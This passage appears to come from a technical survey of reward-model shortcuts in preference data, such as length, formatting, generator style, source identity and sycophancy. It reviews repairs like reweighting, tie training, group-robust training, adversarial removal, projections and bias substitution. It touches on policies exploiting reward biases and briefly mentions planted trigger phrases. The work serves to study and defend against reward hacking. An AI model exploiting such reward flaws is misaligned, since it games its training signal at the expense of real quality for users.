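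The surest repair is to draw both answers from the same model. In the DPO experiment on harmful requests described earlier, this produced much safer policies than having GPT-4o write every chosen answer, although the labelling methods also differed. Choosing harmless topics is not enough. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO on neutral data can make a policy more inclined to agree with users, depending on which two models wrote the answers.

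If new answers are too expensive, the developer can balance the existing comparisons. Suppose model A beats model B in 800 of 1,000 pairs. Counting each of B's 200 wins four times makes the two models' wins equal, so a bonus for A's style no longer lowers the loss. The developer has to do this within each source. If A usually wins in one source and loses in another, the totals can be balanced while the reward model can still learn to favour a different model in each source.

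Balancing also magnifies labelling errors. If raters get 10% of the 1,000 labels wrong at random, about 88 of the 100 mistakes will be among B's 200 wins. Counting those wins four times raises the share of wrong labels from 10% to about 23%. A second rating for each of B's wins would catch many of the mistakes. In Magpie Ultra the base model never wins, so balancing is impossible and the developer has to replace or drop those pairs.

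The same arithmetic works for length. In Anthropic Helpful, where the longer answer wins 59% of the time, the developer can give pairs won by the shorter answer a weight of 59/41, or about 1.44. In RAIL, where the shorter answer wins 66% of the time, pairs won by the longer answer get a weight of 66/34, or about 1.94. After this reweighting, knowing the source no longer helps a model that judges only by which answer is longer. The reweighting also removes any real connection between length and quality.

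### Adding sources

Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 contains a well-known argument for mixing datasets. The developers started with open preference datasets while they collected their own. They saw no harm from the open data and kept it in the mixture because they thought it could help the reward model generalise and make its weaknesses harder for the policy to exploit.

Mixing sources dilutes a rule that works in only one of them. Suppose longer answers win 70% of the time in one source and half the time in four others of equal size. Across the mixture they win 54% of the time, and the best single weight on being longer falls from 0.85 to 0.16. But a reward model that can detect the first source can still use a weight of 0.85 there and zero elsewhere.

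A mixture therefore gives less protection when the model can easily tell its sources apart. In the equal mix of Anthropic Helpful and RAIL, a rule that switches its length preference by source is right 62.5% of the time if it always identifies the source correctly, and 37.5% of the time if it never does. Always picking the shorter answer is right 53.5% of the time. If errors in identifying the source are unrelated to length, the switching rule does better only when it identifies the source correctly more than 64% of the time. Text classifiers are far more accurate than that on sources that are plainly different.

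The best addition is therefore a source that breaks the old surface rule but is hard to recognise. One way to get it is to have new generators answer the prompts already in the mixture. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment suggests that having the same raters judge several kinds of prompt should also help, because it is then harder to tell from the prompt who the rater was.

More pairs from the existing sources would not have the same effect. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) studied features that predict the label without affecting quality. They proved for a simplified form of DPO that the weight on such a feature comes from the distribution of the pairs, so collecting more pairs from the same distribution does not remove that weight.

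Adding data can also fail to improve accuracy. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model on 45,000 human comparisons from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and another on the same comparisons plus 110,000 labelled by a Gemini model. The model trained on the larger mixture did no better on held-out data until they learned a separate weight for each pair.

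### Adding answers to other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) generates extra pairs from the existing data without new labels or rewriting. For each prompt, the method borrows the chosen and rejected answers from each of two other random prompts. For example, the question about red wine on a cotton shirt could borrow two answers to a question about Python loops and two to a request for a birthday poem. With its own two answers, that makes six answers and 15 possible pairs.

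| Pairs for the wine question | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both wine answers | 1 | The original label |
| One wine answer and one borrowed answer | 8 | The wine answer wins |
| Two borrowed answers | 6 | Tie |

The first pair was already in the data, so each prompt gains 14 new ones. In the eight new pairs with a clear winner, every borrowed answer loses twice, whether raters chose or rejected it for its own prompt, so a style that usually wins gives no advantage. In a tie, the training target is a 50% chance for each answer, so any difference in score between the poem and the Python advice raises the loss.

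Many of these pairs are too easy for a reward model to learn much from. Liu's team ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding the kept pairs expanded the original 700,000 to 2.4 million. Both the ordinary and the new model read two answers together and predict the winner, instead of scoring each separately. The two models' results on RewardBench were as follows.

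| RewardBench section | Ordinary training | With borrowed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Chat Hard | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that misleading surface features affect mathematics and code less, so the method helps less there. The reasoning score may also have dropped because RewardBench's mathematics pairs contain the boxed-answer cue described earlier. A model that relied less on formatting would lose some of the points it had gained from that cue.

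The method also shortened the answers of policies trained with DPO on the reward model's labels, from an average of 2,416 characters to 1,723. Their length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Without the ties, the win rate was still 51.7%, so most of the benefit came from the pairs in which an off-topic answer loses. In a separate experiment, the method made best-of-n selection less sensitive to a phrase planted in the training data.

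The method doesn't require the developer to name a shortcut, but it can leave one in place. A reward model could learn to reject off-topic answers, score two off-topic answers equally and still score the longer of two relevant answers higher. That rule fits all the new pairs. The trained policies gave shorter answers, which suggests that the reward models didn't fully learn the rule, at least for length.

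When the training data combines several sources, the method may even train the model to recognise them. Liu and colleagues trained on eight datasets, and by their counts about 74% of randomly borrowed answers come from a different dataset than the prompt. A model could get many of the new pairs right by checking whether the prompt and answer seem to come from the same dataset. Borrowing only within each dataset would prevent this and probably produce harder pairs, because the topics would be closer.

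The labels can also be wrong. If a prompt asks for dangerous instructions and the original rejected answer provides them, the method labels this answer as better than an irrelevant but harmless one. A developer using safety data should leave such pairs out.

### Adding the suspected feature to losing answers

A developer who suspects that a reward model favors a feature can write pairs in which the response with that feature loses. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. They first measured how often each feature coincided with winning in the training data, then tested whether reward models responded to it more than people did.

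In 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. To isolate each feature, the team had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions with more of that feature, then rewrite the results without the added feature, so that both versions in a comparison were rewrites. Three people and four reward models trained on the Skywork data judged each comparison.

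The reward models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time, far above 65.5%. People judging the same rewrites preferred it about as often, so this preference was not clearly a fault. On jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Across all five features, the amount of the feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The training data therefore gives only a rough idea of which preferences a reward model will exaggerate.

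The team looked for training pairs in which neither answer showed the feature. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer and kept the original chosen answer as the preferred one. They mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the data from becoming too unusual, then trained the reward models further.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
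| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people preferred the version with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, though the team reports the reduction as 10.6. RewardBench scores hardly changed.

The two increases show how the method can fail. In every new pair, the rejected answer has the feature, so training pushes the model to penalize it, even where the model's preference for it already matched people's. The CHARM correction overshot in the same way with emojis. Adding the feature to the chosen answer equally often would make the training more neutral toward it.

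The new pairs could also introduce a generator shortcut. GPT-4o rewrote every new losing answer but none of the winners, so a reward model could learn to penalise traces of GPT-4o's rewriting. Having GPT-4o also rewrite the winners without adding the feature would remove this clue. Bharadwaj and colleagues did something similar in their test pairs but not their training pairs.

To repair a source-specific rule, the developer would have to make such pairs in every affected source. If long answers win in one source and short answers win in another, the developer would add more long losing answers to the first and more short losing answers to the second. The five features were all properties of the answers, and the team did not test whether the features' effect on the score varied by source.

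### Training on ties

A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in some surface feature. Choosing the winner at random teaches the model to ignore that feature when comparing answers. Unlike a rewritten losing answer, a tie doesn't teach the model to dislike the feature.

The theory from Moya and colleagues shows how this works. Take one feature that measures quality and one surface feature, and let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ be their average differences, chosen minus rejected. Scale both features so that the average squared difference is 1, and let $\rho$ be the average product of the two differences. While the score gaps are small, training gives the surface feature a weight of

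$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c}{1 - \rho^2},$$

where $\beta$ is the constant in the DPO loss. Even if the feature is equally common in chosen and rejected answers, so that $\mu_s = 0$, it can still receive some weight through its correlation with quality. Balancing a feature may therefore not be enough to make a reward model ignore it.

We now add $k$ ties for every ordinary pair. The answers in each tie differ by one unit on the surface feature but are equal in quality. Because the winner of each tie is random, the ties leave the numerator unchanged, but the denominator becomes $1 + k - \rho^2$. In the table, we set $\mu_c = 0.4$, $\mu_s = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$, and leave out the factor $2/\beta$.

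| Ties per ordinary pair | Weight on the surface feature | Weight on quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

The surface feature loses most of its weight, and quality gains a little weight. The proof is for DPO with fixed features, but a Bradley-Terry reward model that sums weighted features has the same kind of loss. Moya's team also report that tie training made large language models rely less on spurious features without lowering accuracy on ordinary test data.

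Training on many ties takes a lot of compute, and some ties have little effect. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) choose the ties where an already trained model's scores for the two answers differ most. The strength of the correction is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the gap between the scores. This factor is about 0.10 for a gap of 0.2, about 0.76 for a gap of 2, and zero when the model already scores the answers equally.

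They tested this with DPO on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In one task, the model had to recommend the better of two hotels, and irrelevant details such as the building's age predicted the right choice in training. In the other, the safer of two answers usually had more emojis. The test data reversed both patterns. They made ties by replacing the irrelevant hotel details in a winning answer or removing its emojis.

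| Task | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

In both tasks, the team knew which feature was misleading and how to change it without affecting quality. People rarely know both for real preference data. If an edit does change the quality, a good reward model will give the two versions very different scores, and the selection method will favour that pair even though it is wrongly labelled a tie. People should therefore check the selected ties before training.

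A developer may already have suitable ties for generator styles. Liu and colleagues mention that the creators of their training mixture deleted pairs with similar quality scores because the labels on such pairs were more likely to be wrong. The developer could instead keep those pairs as ties when different models wrote the two answers. This would weaken the models' styles as a clue without anyone having to describe them.

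Correcting a source-specific rule takes ties from every source. Ties between long and short answers to HH-RLHF prompts might weaken a preference for length on those prompts but leave it intact on Reddit posts. The ties also depend on the raters. If all the raters for a source like padding, they will not call a padded answer and a plain one a tie. In the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the first paper, one participant accepts that the method can't take a model beyond the best available standard of judgement.

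### Reweighting with a benchmark

Reweighting keeps the existing pairs and changes how much each counts in training. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench, which groups its comparisons by style, to calculate weights for the Skywork pairs. In the Easy group the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the Normal group the styles match, and in the Hard group the wrong answer is more elaborate. A reward model that ignored style should do about equally well on all three.

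The method, called patterning, starts with a trained reward model and samples many slightly altered versions of it. For each training pair, it measures whether the versions with a lower loss on that pair also have a lower loss on each benchmark group. These measurements predict how the benchmark losses would change if the pair counted for more. The method then solves for the smallest changes to the pairs' weights that should raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard, and the team retrains the reward model with the new weights. If a pair's weight comes out negative, as 5.3% did with the simplest target, the team swaps its chosen and rejected answers.

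The table gives average accuracy over five runs with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The detailed target has separate goals for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question.

| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Simple target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Detailed target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

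With the simple target, the model relied less on style and the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, but average accuracy didn't improve. The team used RM-Bench both to calculate the weights and to measure the result, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test.

The simple target had a serious side effect on RM-Bench's harmless questions that sound dangerous, for which a full answer should beat a refusal. Accuracy on the Easy version of these questions fell by 44 points. Wang's team traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer had beaten a short refusal, 93% of them from the WildGuard safety dataset. The method had cut these pairs' average weight to 0.27, even though most of them taught the model not to refuse harmless requests. Restoring their weight to 1 reduced the drop to 13 points.

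In those pairs, length correlated with answer quality for a legitimate reason, so correcting for length across the whole mixture also removed a useful signal. The simple target also left Magpie Ultra with an average weight of 0.92, close to the overall average of 0.97, even though the writer's identity reveals the label in all its pairs. RM-Bench varies length and formatting, so there was little reason for the method to correct a generator shortcut.

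A developer could aim the method at the source by replacing RM-Bench with the restyled prompts described earlier, or with pairs in which the usually weaker generator wrote the better answer. The developer would not need to know which words reveal the source. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would be expensive, since calculating the weights took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips. The same weights also raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 points for a larger one, but by only 2.8 points for a Llama model.

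Weighting whole datasets takes less work, but it can't remove a rule that predicts the preferred answer within a dataset. If longer answers win 59% of the time in Anthropic Helpful, halving the weight of every pair in that dataset leaves the rate at 59%.

### Learning weights from trusted comparisons

Driss and colleagues look for training-pair weights that give a reward model the lowest loss on a small set of trusted comparisons. This doesn't require a benchmark that isolates a bias. Their method trains a reward model, calculates how a small change in each pair's weight would have affected the final loss on the trusted set, adjusts the weights and repeats.

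In one test they trained on 155,577 human comparisons from Arena and used 6,796 trusted comparisons about science, mathematics and coding. The loss on separate test pairs from the same collection fell from 0.663 with equal weights to 0.557 with the method. Guessing gives 0.693, so the model with equal weights had learned little that applied to these questions. When they added comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, the method gave those comparisons less weight and in most cases recovered the lost performance.

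The trusted set determines which shortcuts the method can remove. If longer answers usually win in both the training data and the trusted set, pairs that teach a preference for length will look valuable and may gain weight. In the science and mathematics test, the trusted and test pairs came from the same collection, so a shortcut present in both would also have lowered the test loss. To expose a source shortcut, the trusted set should include prompts in each source's style, with answers from the same generators and labels from the same raters.

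The team also chose weights to make the reward model rank language models correctly. Across nine tests on language models that weren't used to choose the weights, the median correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.83 to 0.95. The higher correlation is useful for comparing language models, but it doesn't show that the reward model can recognise upsets.

Keeping only the pairs that seem most useful can itself create a shortcut. When Driss and colleagues did this with older methods, small selections tended to favour longer answers. A developer should therefore rerun the length and word-count predictors on the repaired data, using the new weights, before another full training run.

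## Changing the training objective or the finished score

If a developer can't change the comparisons, perhaps because the models that wrote the answers are no longer available, they can change the training loss instead. If someone else trained the reward model on private data, the developer can only correct its hidden states or its scores.

### Training for the worst source

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the whole mixture, so a reward model can do badly on a small source at little cost. Group-robust training minimises the loss on whichever source is currently worst:

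$$\min_{r}\;\max_{d}\; L_d(r),$$

where $L_d$ is the average Bradley-Terry loss on source $d$. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) traces the idea to work from 2018 and 2019 on models that did well on average but poorly in some settings.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, write this objective for a reward model and then convert it into a DPO loss. Their algorithm gives each group a weight that grows exponentially with the group's accumulated loss. Suppose two sources start with equal weights and have constant losses of 0.70 and 0.50. If each update multiplies a source's weight by $e^{0.1 \times \text{loss}}$, the source with the higher loss has 88% of the total weight after 100 updates. In tests on opinion data from different populations, the method improved results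 for the worst-off groups. Ramesh and colleagues warn that average performance may fall, while *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), which reviews the original technique, describes the drop as small.

The choice of groups determines whether this helps with a source shortcut. For example, we can compare two reward models on the equal mix of Anthropic Helpful and RAIL, one that ignores length and one that uses the earlier source-specific length rule.

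| How the developer groups the pairs | Worst group's loss, ignoring length | Worst group's loss, using the source-specific rule |
|---|---|---|
| By source | 0.693 | 0.677 |
| By source and by whether the longer answer won | 0.693 | 1.079 |

Group-robust training with one group per source encourages the shortcut, because the shortcut lowers the loss on both sources. Using four groups puts the pairs that break the shortcut's rule in groups of their own, where the rule makes the loss much worse. The equivalent for a generator shortcut is a separate group for pairs in which the generator that usually loses wins.

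The developer therefore has to know which rule to suspect. The method also doesn't distinguish neglected groups from badly labelled ones, so it amplifies labelling errors among the upsets, as balancing the generators does.

Ramesh and colleagues also add each group's name to the prompt, because they want the policy to serve groups with different tastes. A developer trying to remove a source shortcut would leave the name out. *TPO* (2026) extends the DPO version to allow for changes in the prompts and labels within each group, but the developer still has to define the groups.

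### Removing the source with an adversary

Another option is to train the reward model so that a classifier can't identify the source from its hidden states. Let $\theta$ be the language model's weights, $\phi$ the weights that turn a hidden state into a score, and $\psi$ the weights of the source classifier. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\max_{\psi}\; L_{\mathrm{BT}}(\theta, \phi) - \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{source}}(\theta, \psi).$$

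The classifier learns to reduce its error, $L_{\mathrm{source}}$, and the language model learns to increase that error while still predicting preferences. The survey *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019) credits Ganin and Lempitsky with a simple way to do this. A "gradient reversal layer" between the two multiplies the classifier's training signal by $-\lambda$ before it reaches the language model.

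Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, trained reward models with an adversary to transfer preferences from a domain with labels to one without. The adversary was a critic, rather than a classifier, that estimated the Wasserstein distance between the two domains' hidden states, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. They trained the language model to reduce that distance.

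Their most relevant experiment used three Reddit forums from SHP. A Gemma model rewrote the training data in formal English, while the test data kept the original slang and spelling mistakes. The labels in both came from the same kind of Reddit votes, so the two sets differed mainly in writing style.

| Forum | Trained on formal text only | With the adversary | Trained on labelled original text |
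|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | 71% | 76% | 77% |
| Science questions | 63% | 65% | 67% |
| Simple explanations | 67% | 70% | 74% |

The adversary recovered between half and five-sixths of the gap on the first two forums and less on the third. When Wu and Choudhury translated the test data into Korean, Thai and Chinese instead, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%.

However, hiding the source from a classifier doesn't guarantee that a source-specific rule is gone. Suppose one entry of the final hidden state is +1 for the longer answer in Anthropic Helpful and for the shorter answer in RAIL, and −1 for the other answer in each pair. Half the answers in each source have +1, so a classifier can't use the entry to tell where an answer came from. The reward model could still use it to apply the source-specific length rule in full. As with erasing source information from a trained model,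 the adversary would have to act on earlier layers, and the developer would still need to test the result with restyled prompts.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient reversal without source labels. It splits the hidden state into two parts and computes the score from only one. An adversary tries to predict the preference from the other part, and the reversed gradient removes the information that makes this possible. This keeps useful information out of the unused part, but shortcuts can still enter the part that determines the score. If a generator's style predicts the preference label in training, it could end up there along with real signs of quality.

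### Penalising measured surface features

Ye and colleagues don't need source labels, but they do need a list of suspected features. Their theory treats changes such as lengthening an answer or altering its tone as a group in the mathematical sense, meaning a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. They define a kernel, a measure of similarity between two answers, that averages over every transformed version of both:

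$$K(y_c, y_r \mid x) = \int\!\!\int \kappa(g y_c,\, g' y_r \mid x)\; d\mu(g)\, d\mu(g').$$

Here $\kappa$ is an ordinary similarity measure, $g$ and $g'$ are transformations, and $\mu$ weights them evenly. The result is "group-invariant" because transforming either answer does not change it.

Nobody can calculate that average for real text, so the training loss uses measured features instead:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\Delta r - \lambda_1 K_{\mathrm{inv}}\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho_j^2, \qquad K_{\mathrm{inv}} = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \Phi_j(y_c) - \Phi_j(y_r)\rVert^2}{\omega_j^2}\right).$$

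$\Delta r$ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, and $\Phi_j$ measures feature $j$. The weights $\alpha_j$ sum to 1, and $\omega_j$ sets how quickly similarity falls as the feature differs. The last term penalises $\rho_j$, the correlation between the scores and feature $j$ within a training batch.

The kernel term is largest when two answers have the same surface features, so the reward model needs a wider margin for pairs that those features can't explain. The effect is small at the team's settings, where $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1. For a pair with a margin of 0.8, the training signal is about 7% stronger when the features are identical than when they are completely different. This practical kernel also lacks the invariance of the theoretical one, because lengthening one answer changes the kernel's value.

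The team's Llama model, trained on a mixture of eight datasets, scored 87.8% on RewardBench. An ordinary model from the RLHFlow project, which assembled the mixture, scored 84.7%. On RM-Bench, the scores from the team's model had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. However, the model got 90.6% of the Easy comparisons right but only 46.9% of the Hard ones, in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, so it evidently still favoured elaborate answers.

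A correlation across a whole batch can also miss a source-specific rule, because opposite effects in two sources can cancel. Calculating $\rho_j$ separately for each source would fix this. Another problem is that the team's list of features includes GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness, and penalising a reward model for tracking helpfulness seems likely to do harm.

### Down-weighting pairs that harmless edits can change

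Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, judge each training pair by how the current reward model reacts to edits. Before training, simple rules produce versions of the chosen answer with plainer formatting, less padding or fewer stock phrases. During training, the method compares the original margin $m_i$ with the margin $m_{i,k}$ after edit $k$. The pair's sensitivity and weight are

$$s_i = \frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i}\Big(|m_i - m_{i,k}| + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[m_{i,k} < 0]\Big), \qquad w_i = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s_i),$$

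where $K_i$ is the number of edits and $\mu$ is an extra penalty when an edit makes the rejected answer win. If removing bullet points cuts a margin from 0.8 to 0.3, the sensitivity is 0.5 and the pair counts half as much in the next update. If the margin drops to −0.2, the weight falls to the minimum of 0.1.

The team trained two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3-Preference. These are their results on RM-Bench.

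| Model | Training | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 91.3% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Reweighted | 91.1% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 90.3% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reweighted | 90.4% | 54.4% | 74.2% |

Accuracy rose on Hard comparisons and did not fall on Easy ones, as expected if the models relied less on style. The gains on RewardBench 2 were smaller, at 2.6 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.1 for the larger one.

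The weights need to be recalculated as the reward model trains. When the team calculated them only once, before training, the smaller model's overall accuracy fell to 66.4%, lower than with ordinary training. At that stage the reward model hasn't yet learned the shortcut, so the way its scores change after the edits is a poor predictor of which pairs will teach it the shortcut. Updating the weights more often gave steadily better results.

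HelpSteer3-Preference is a single dataset, so these results don't show whether the method works on source shortcuts. To adapt it, a developer could rewrite each prompt in another source's style and reduce the weight of pairs whose margins change. For a generator shortcut, a different model could paraphrase the chosen answer instead. Either version could fail if nearly every pair in a source reinforces the same shortcut, because the method would then discard most of that source without replacing it. Sensitivity also depends on the scale of the scores, so if all the scores doubled during training, every pair's sensitivity would double too, even if the model's rankings stayed the same.

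### Staying close to the pretrained model

Le and colleagues need neither source labels nor a list of features. They suspected that training on one preference dataset pulls a model's hidden states towards the peculiarities of that dataset. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the original language model and penalises the reward model for moving away from it:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{pref}} + \lambda\big[D(x, y_a) + D(x, y_b)\big], \qquad D(x, y) = \frac{1}{dT}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - h_t^{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2.$$

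$L_{\mathrm{pref}}$ is the preference loss. For each of the $T$ tokens in an answer, $D$ compares the final-layer state $h_t$ with the frozen copy's. Each state has $d$ entries. The team used $\lambda = 10^{-4}$. Stronger anchoring usually lowered accuracy because the model couldn't adapt enough to the task.

A smaller model supplied the training labels, as in the team's other main experiments. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on datasets it hadn't trained on.

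| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary training | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | 68.7% | 71.8% |
| Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | 68.9% | 66.3% |
| Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback | 70.5% | 71.1% |
| UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3 | 70.3% | 70.5% |
| UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful | 62.7% | 66.6% |

Five of the six results improved, two of them only slightly. The sixth, for Qwen3-8B moving from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, fell from 59.4% to 56.8% with anchoring, and changing the anchoring strength or layer didn't help. In one representative run, the method added about 14% to the training time.

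Across all 24 combinations of training and test dataset, the average distance from a model trained on the test dataset's original labels fell from 6.4 points to 5.5. The gold-transfer gap from the team's earlier comparison accounts for about 5.2 points of each figure. Anchoring therefore removed most of the damage from the weaker model's labels but barely reduced the gap between datasets, where a source shortcut would appear.

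Anchoring may also fail to hide a pair's source, because keeping a reward model close to its starting point may preserve information the network already encodes. Liu and He's experiment with frozen image features showed that networks can encode the origin of their inputs before any reward training.

### Removing a direction from a finished model

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. They collect hidden states for two sets of answers that differ mainly in one feature, such as long and short correct solutions to the same mathematics problems. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$. They then remove some or all of each hidden state's component along that direction:

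$$h_{\mathrm{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top} h)\, p.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is a null-space projection, which removes the entire component along $p$. Suppose hidden states have two entries, $p = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the score is the sum of the entries. A padded answer has $h = (2, 1)$ and scores 3. A concise answer that says the same thing has $h = (1.7, 0.6)$ and scores 2.3. The padded answer's component along $p$ is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$, so the projection subtracts $(1.2, 1.6)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. The concise answer's component is 1.5, and subtracting $(0.9, 1.2)$ also leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, so both answers now score 0.2.

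The team applied this projection to five reward models and reduced three biases. The older OpenAssistant model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, and the projection reduced both errors. All five models preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged one, and removing an "uncertainty" direction weakened that preference. Removing directions for an answer's position in a list made three of the models more consistent.

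Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed.

| Direction removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.1% |
| Length | 69.3% |
| Position | 69.3% |
| Uncertainty | 70.1% |
| All three | 69.3% |

The team's statistical test supports only the weaker claim that the loss is smaller than five points. A five-point difference is enough to separate the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

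The strength of the correction also matters. In a test of whether reward models favour confident wording only for correct answers, the full-strength correction raised the correlation for one Skywork model from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowered it for another from 0.35 to 0.13. At half strength, the correction left the second model unchanged at 0.35.

Fein and colleagues think style sensitivity is hard to fix this way because style is mixed with content and may depend on the prompt in several ways. A source-specific rule poses a similar problem. The projection changes only how the final hidden state becomes a score, so it can weaken a general preference for long answers. It generally can't undo a preference that earlier layers have already reversed between sources, so that long answers score higher from one source and lower from another.

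*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a more selective version based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. The method finds the features that become much more active when edits change the wording but not the substance, then suppresses them during scoring. The paper's edits are paraphrases, added phrases and planted trigger words, but restyled prompts could be used instead.

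### When suppressing one bias strengthens another

Surface features tend to occur together, so a policy that can no longer raise its score through length may learn to raise it through confident wording instead. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can happen with any repair aimed at a single feature.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from an answer's score for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

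| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change in both. Because multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have called the repair a success. The rise in confidence was small next to the 15-point fall in TriviaQA accuracy, though, and some of that fall may have been overcorrection, from a penalty harsh enough to cut useful content.

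Lamparth and colleagues sort the possible outcomes of a repair by what happens to the trained policy.

| Real quality of the policy's answers | Other surface features stay the same | Another surface feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that no benchmark based on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if it includes each answer's true quality. In the proof, the reward model, the repair and the benchmark stay the same, and changing only the policy's starting point can lead to substitution, overcorrection, or success with or without a side effect. The benchmark can't distinguish these outcomes because it contains none of the answers that the trained policy goes on to write.

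The team also retested two published repairs for length bias by using the repaired reward models to choose among many answers. The older repair fits a curve to the relationship between length and score and subtracts it. This cut the average correlation between length and score on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four reward models then favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this preference was stronger than their original length bias. The other repair, Fein's projection, still improved results for four of the five reward models. The team also surveyed 30 published repairs and found none published with enough information to rule out substitution.

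To answer this criticism, the developer of a repair has to report four things.

1. **The effect on a policy.** The developer trains a policy or selects answers with the reward model before and after the repair, then compares the real quality of the results.
2. **Features the repair didn't target.** Lamparth and colleagues suggest at least length, confidence and sycophancy. For a source repair, resemblance to each generator's style belongs on the list too.
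3. **The spread of the scores.** Doubling every score leaves the rankings alone but has the same effect on reinforcement learning as halving the penalty $\beta$ for drifting from the reference model.
4. **More than one starting policy.** The team recommends at least two from different model families, along with a version of the repair that ignores offsets shared by all answers to a prompt.

Even a full report covers only the features on the list, so the policy could still have moved to a bias that nobody measured.

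### What the reward model loses with the source

Removing source information is safest when raters in every source applied the same standard. In the earlier example, there were two sources of coding pairs, and raters were told to check for comments in only one. Suppose raters chose the commented version 80% of the time in that source and 40% of the time in the other. A reward model that uses the source can predict 70% of the choices in an equal mix correctly. Without the source, the model has to prefer comments in both sources or in neither, so it can predict at most 60% correctly, and the ten points it loses reflect a real difference in what people wanted.

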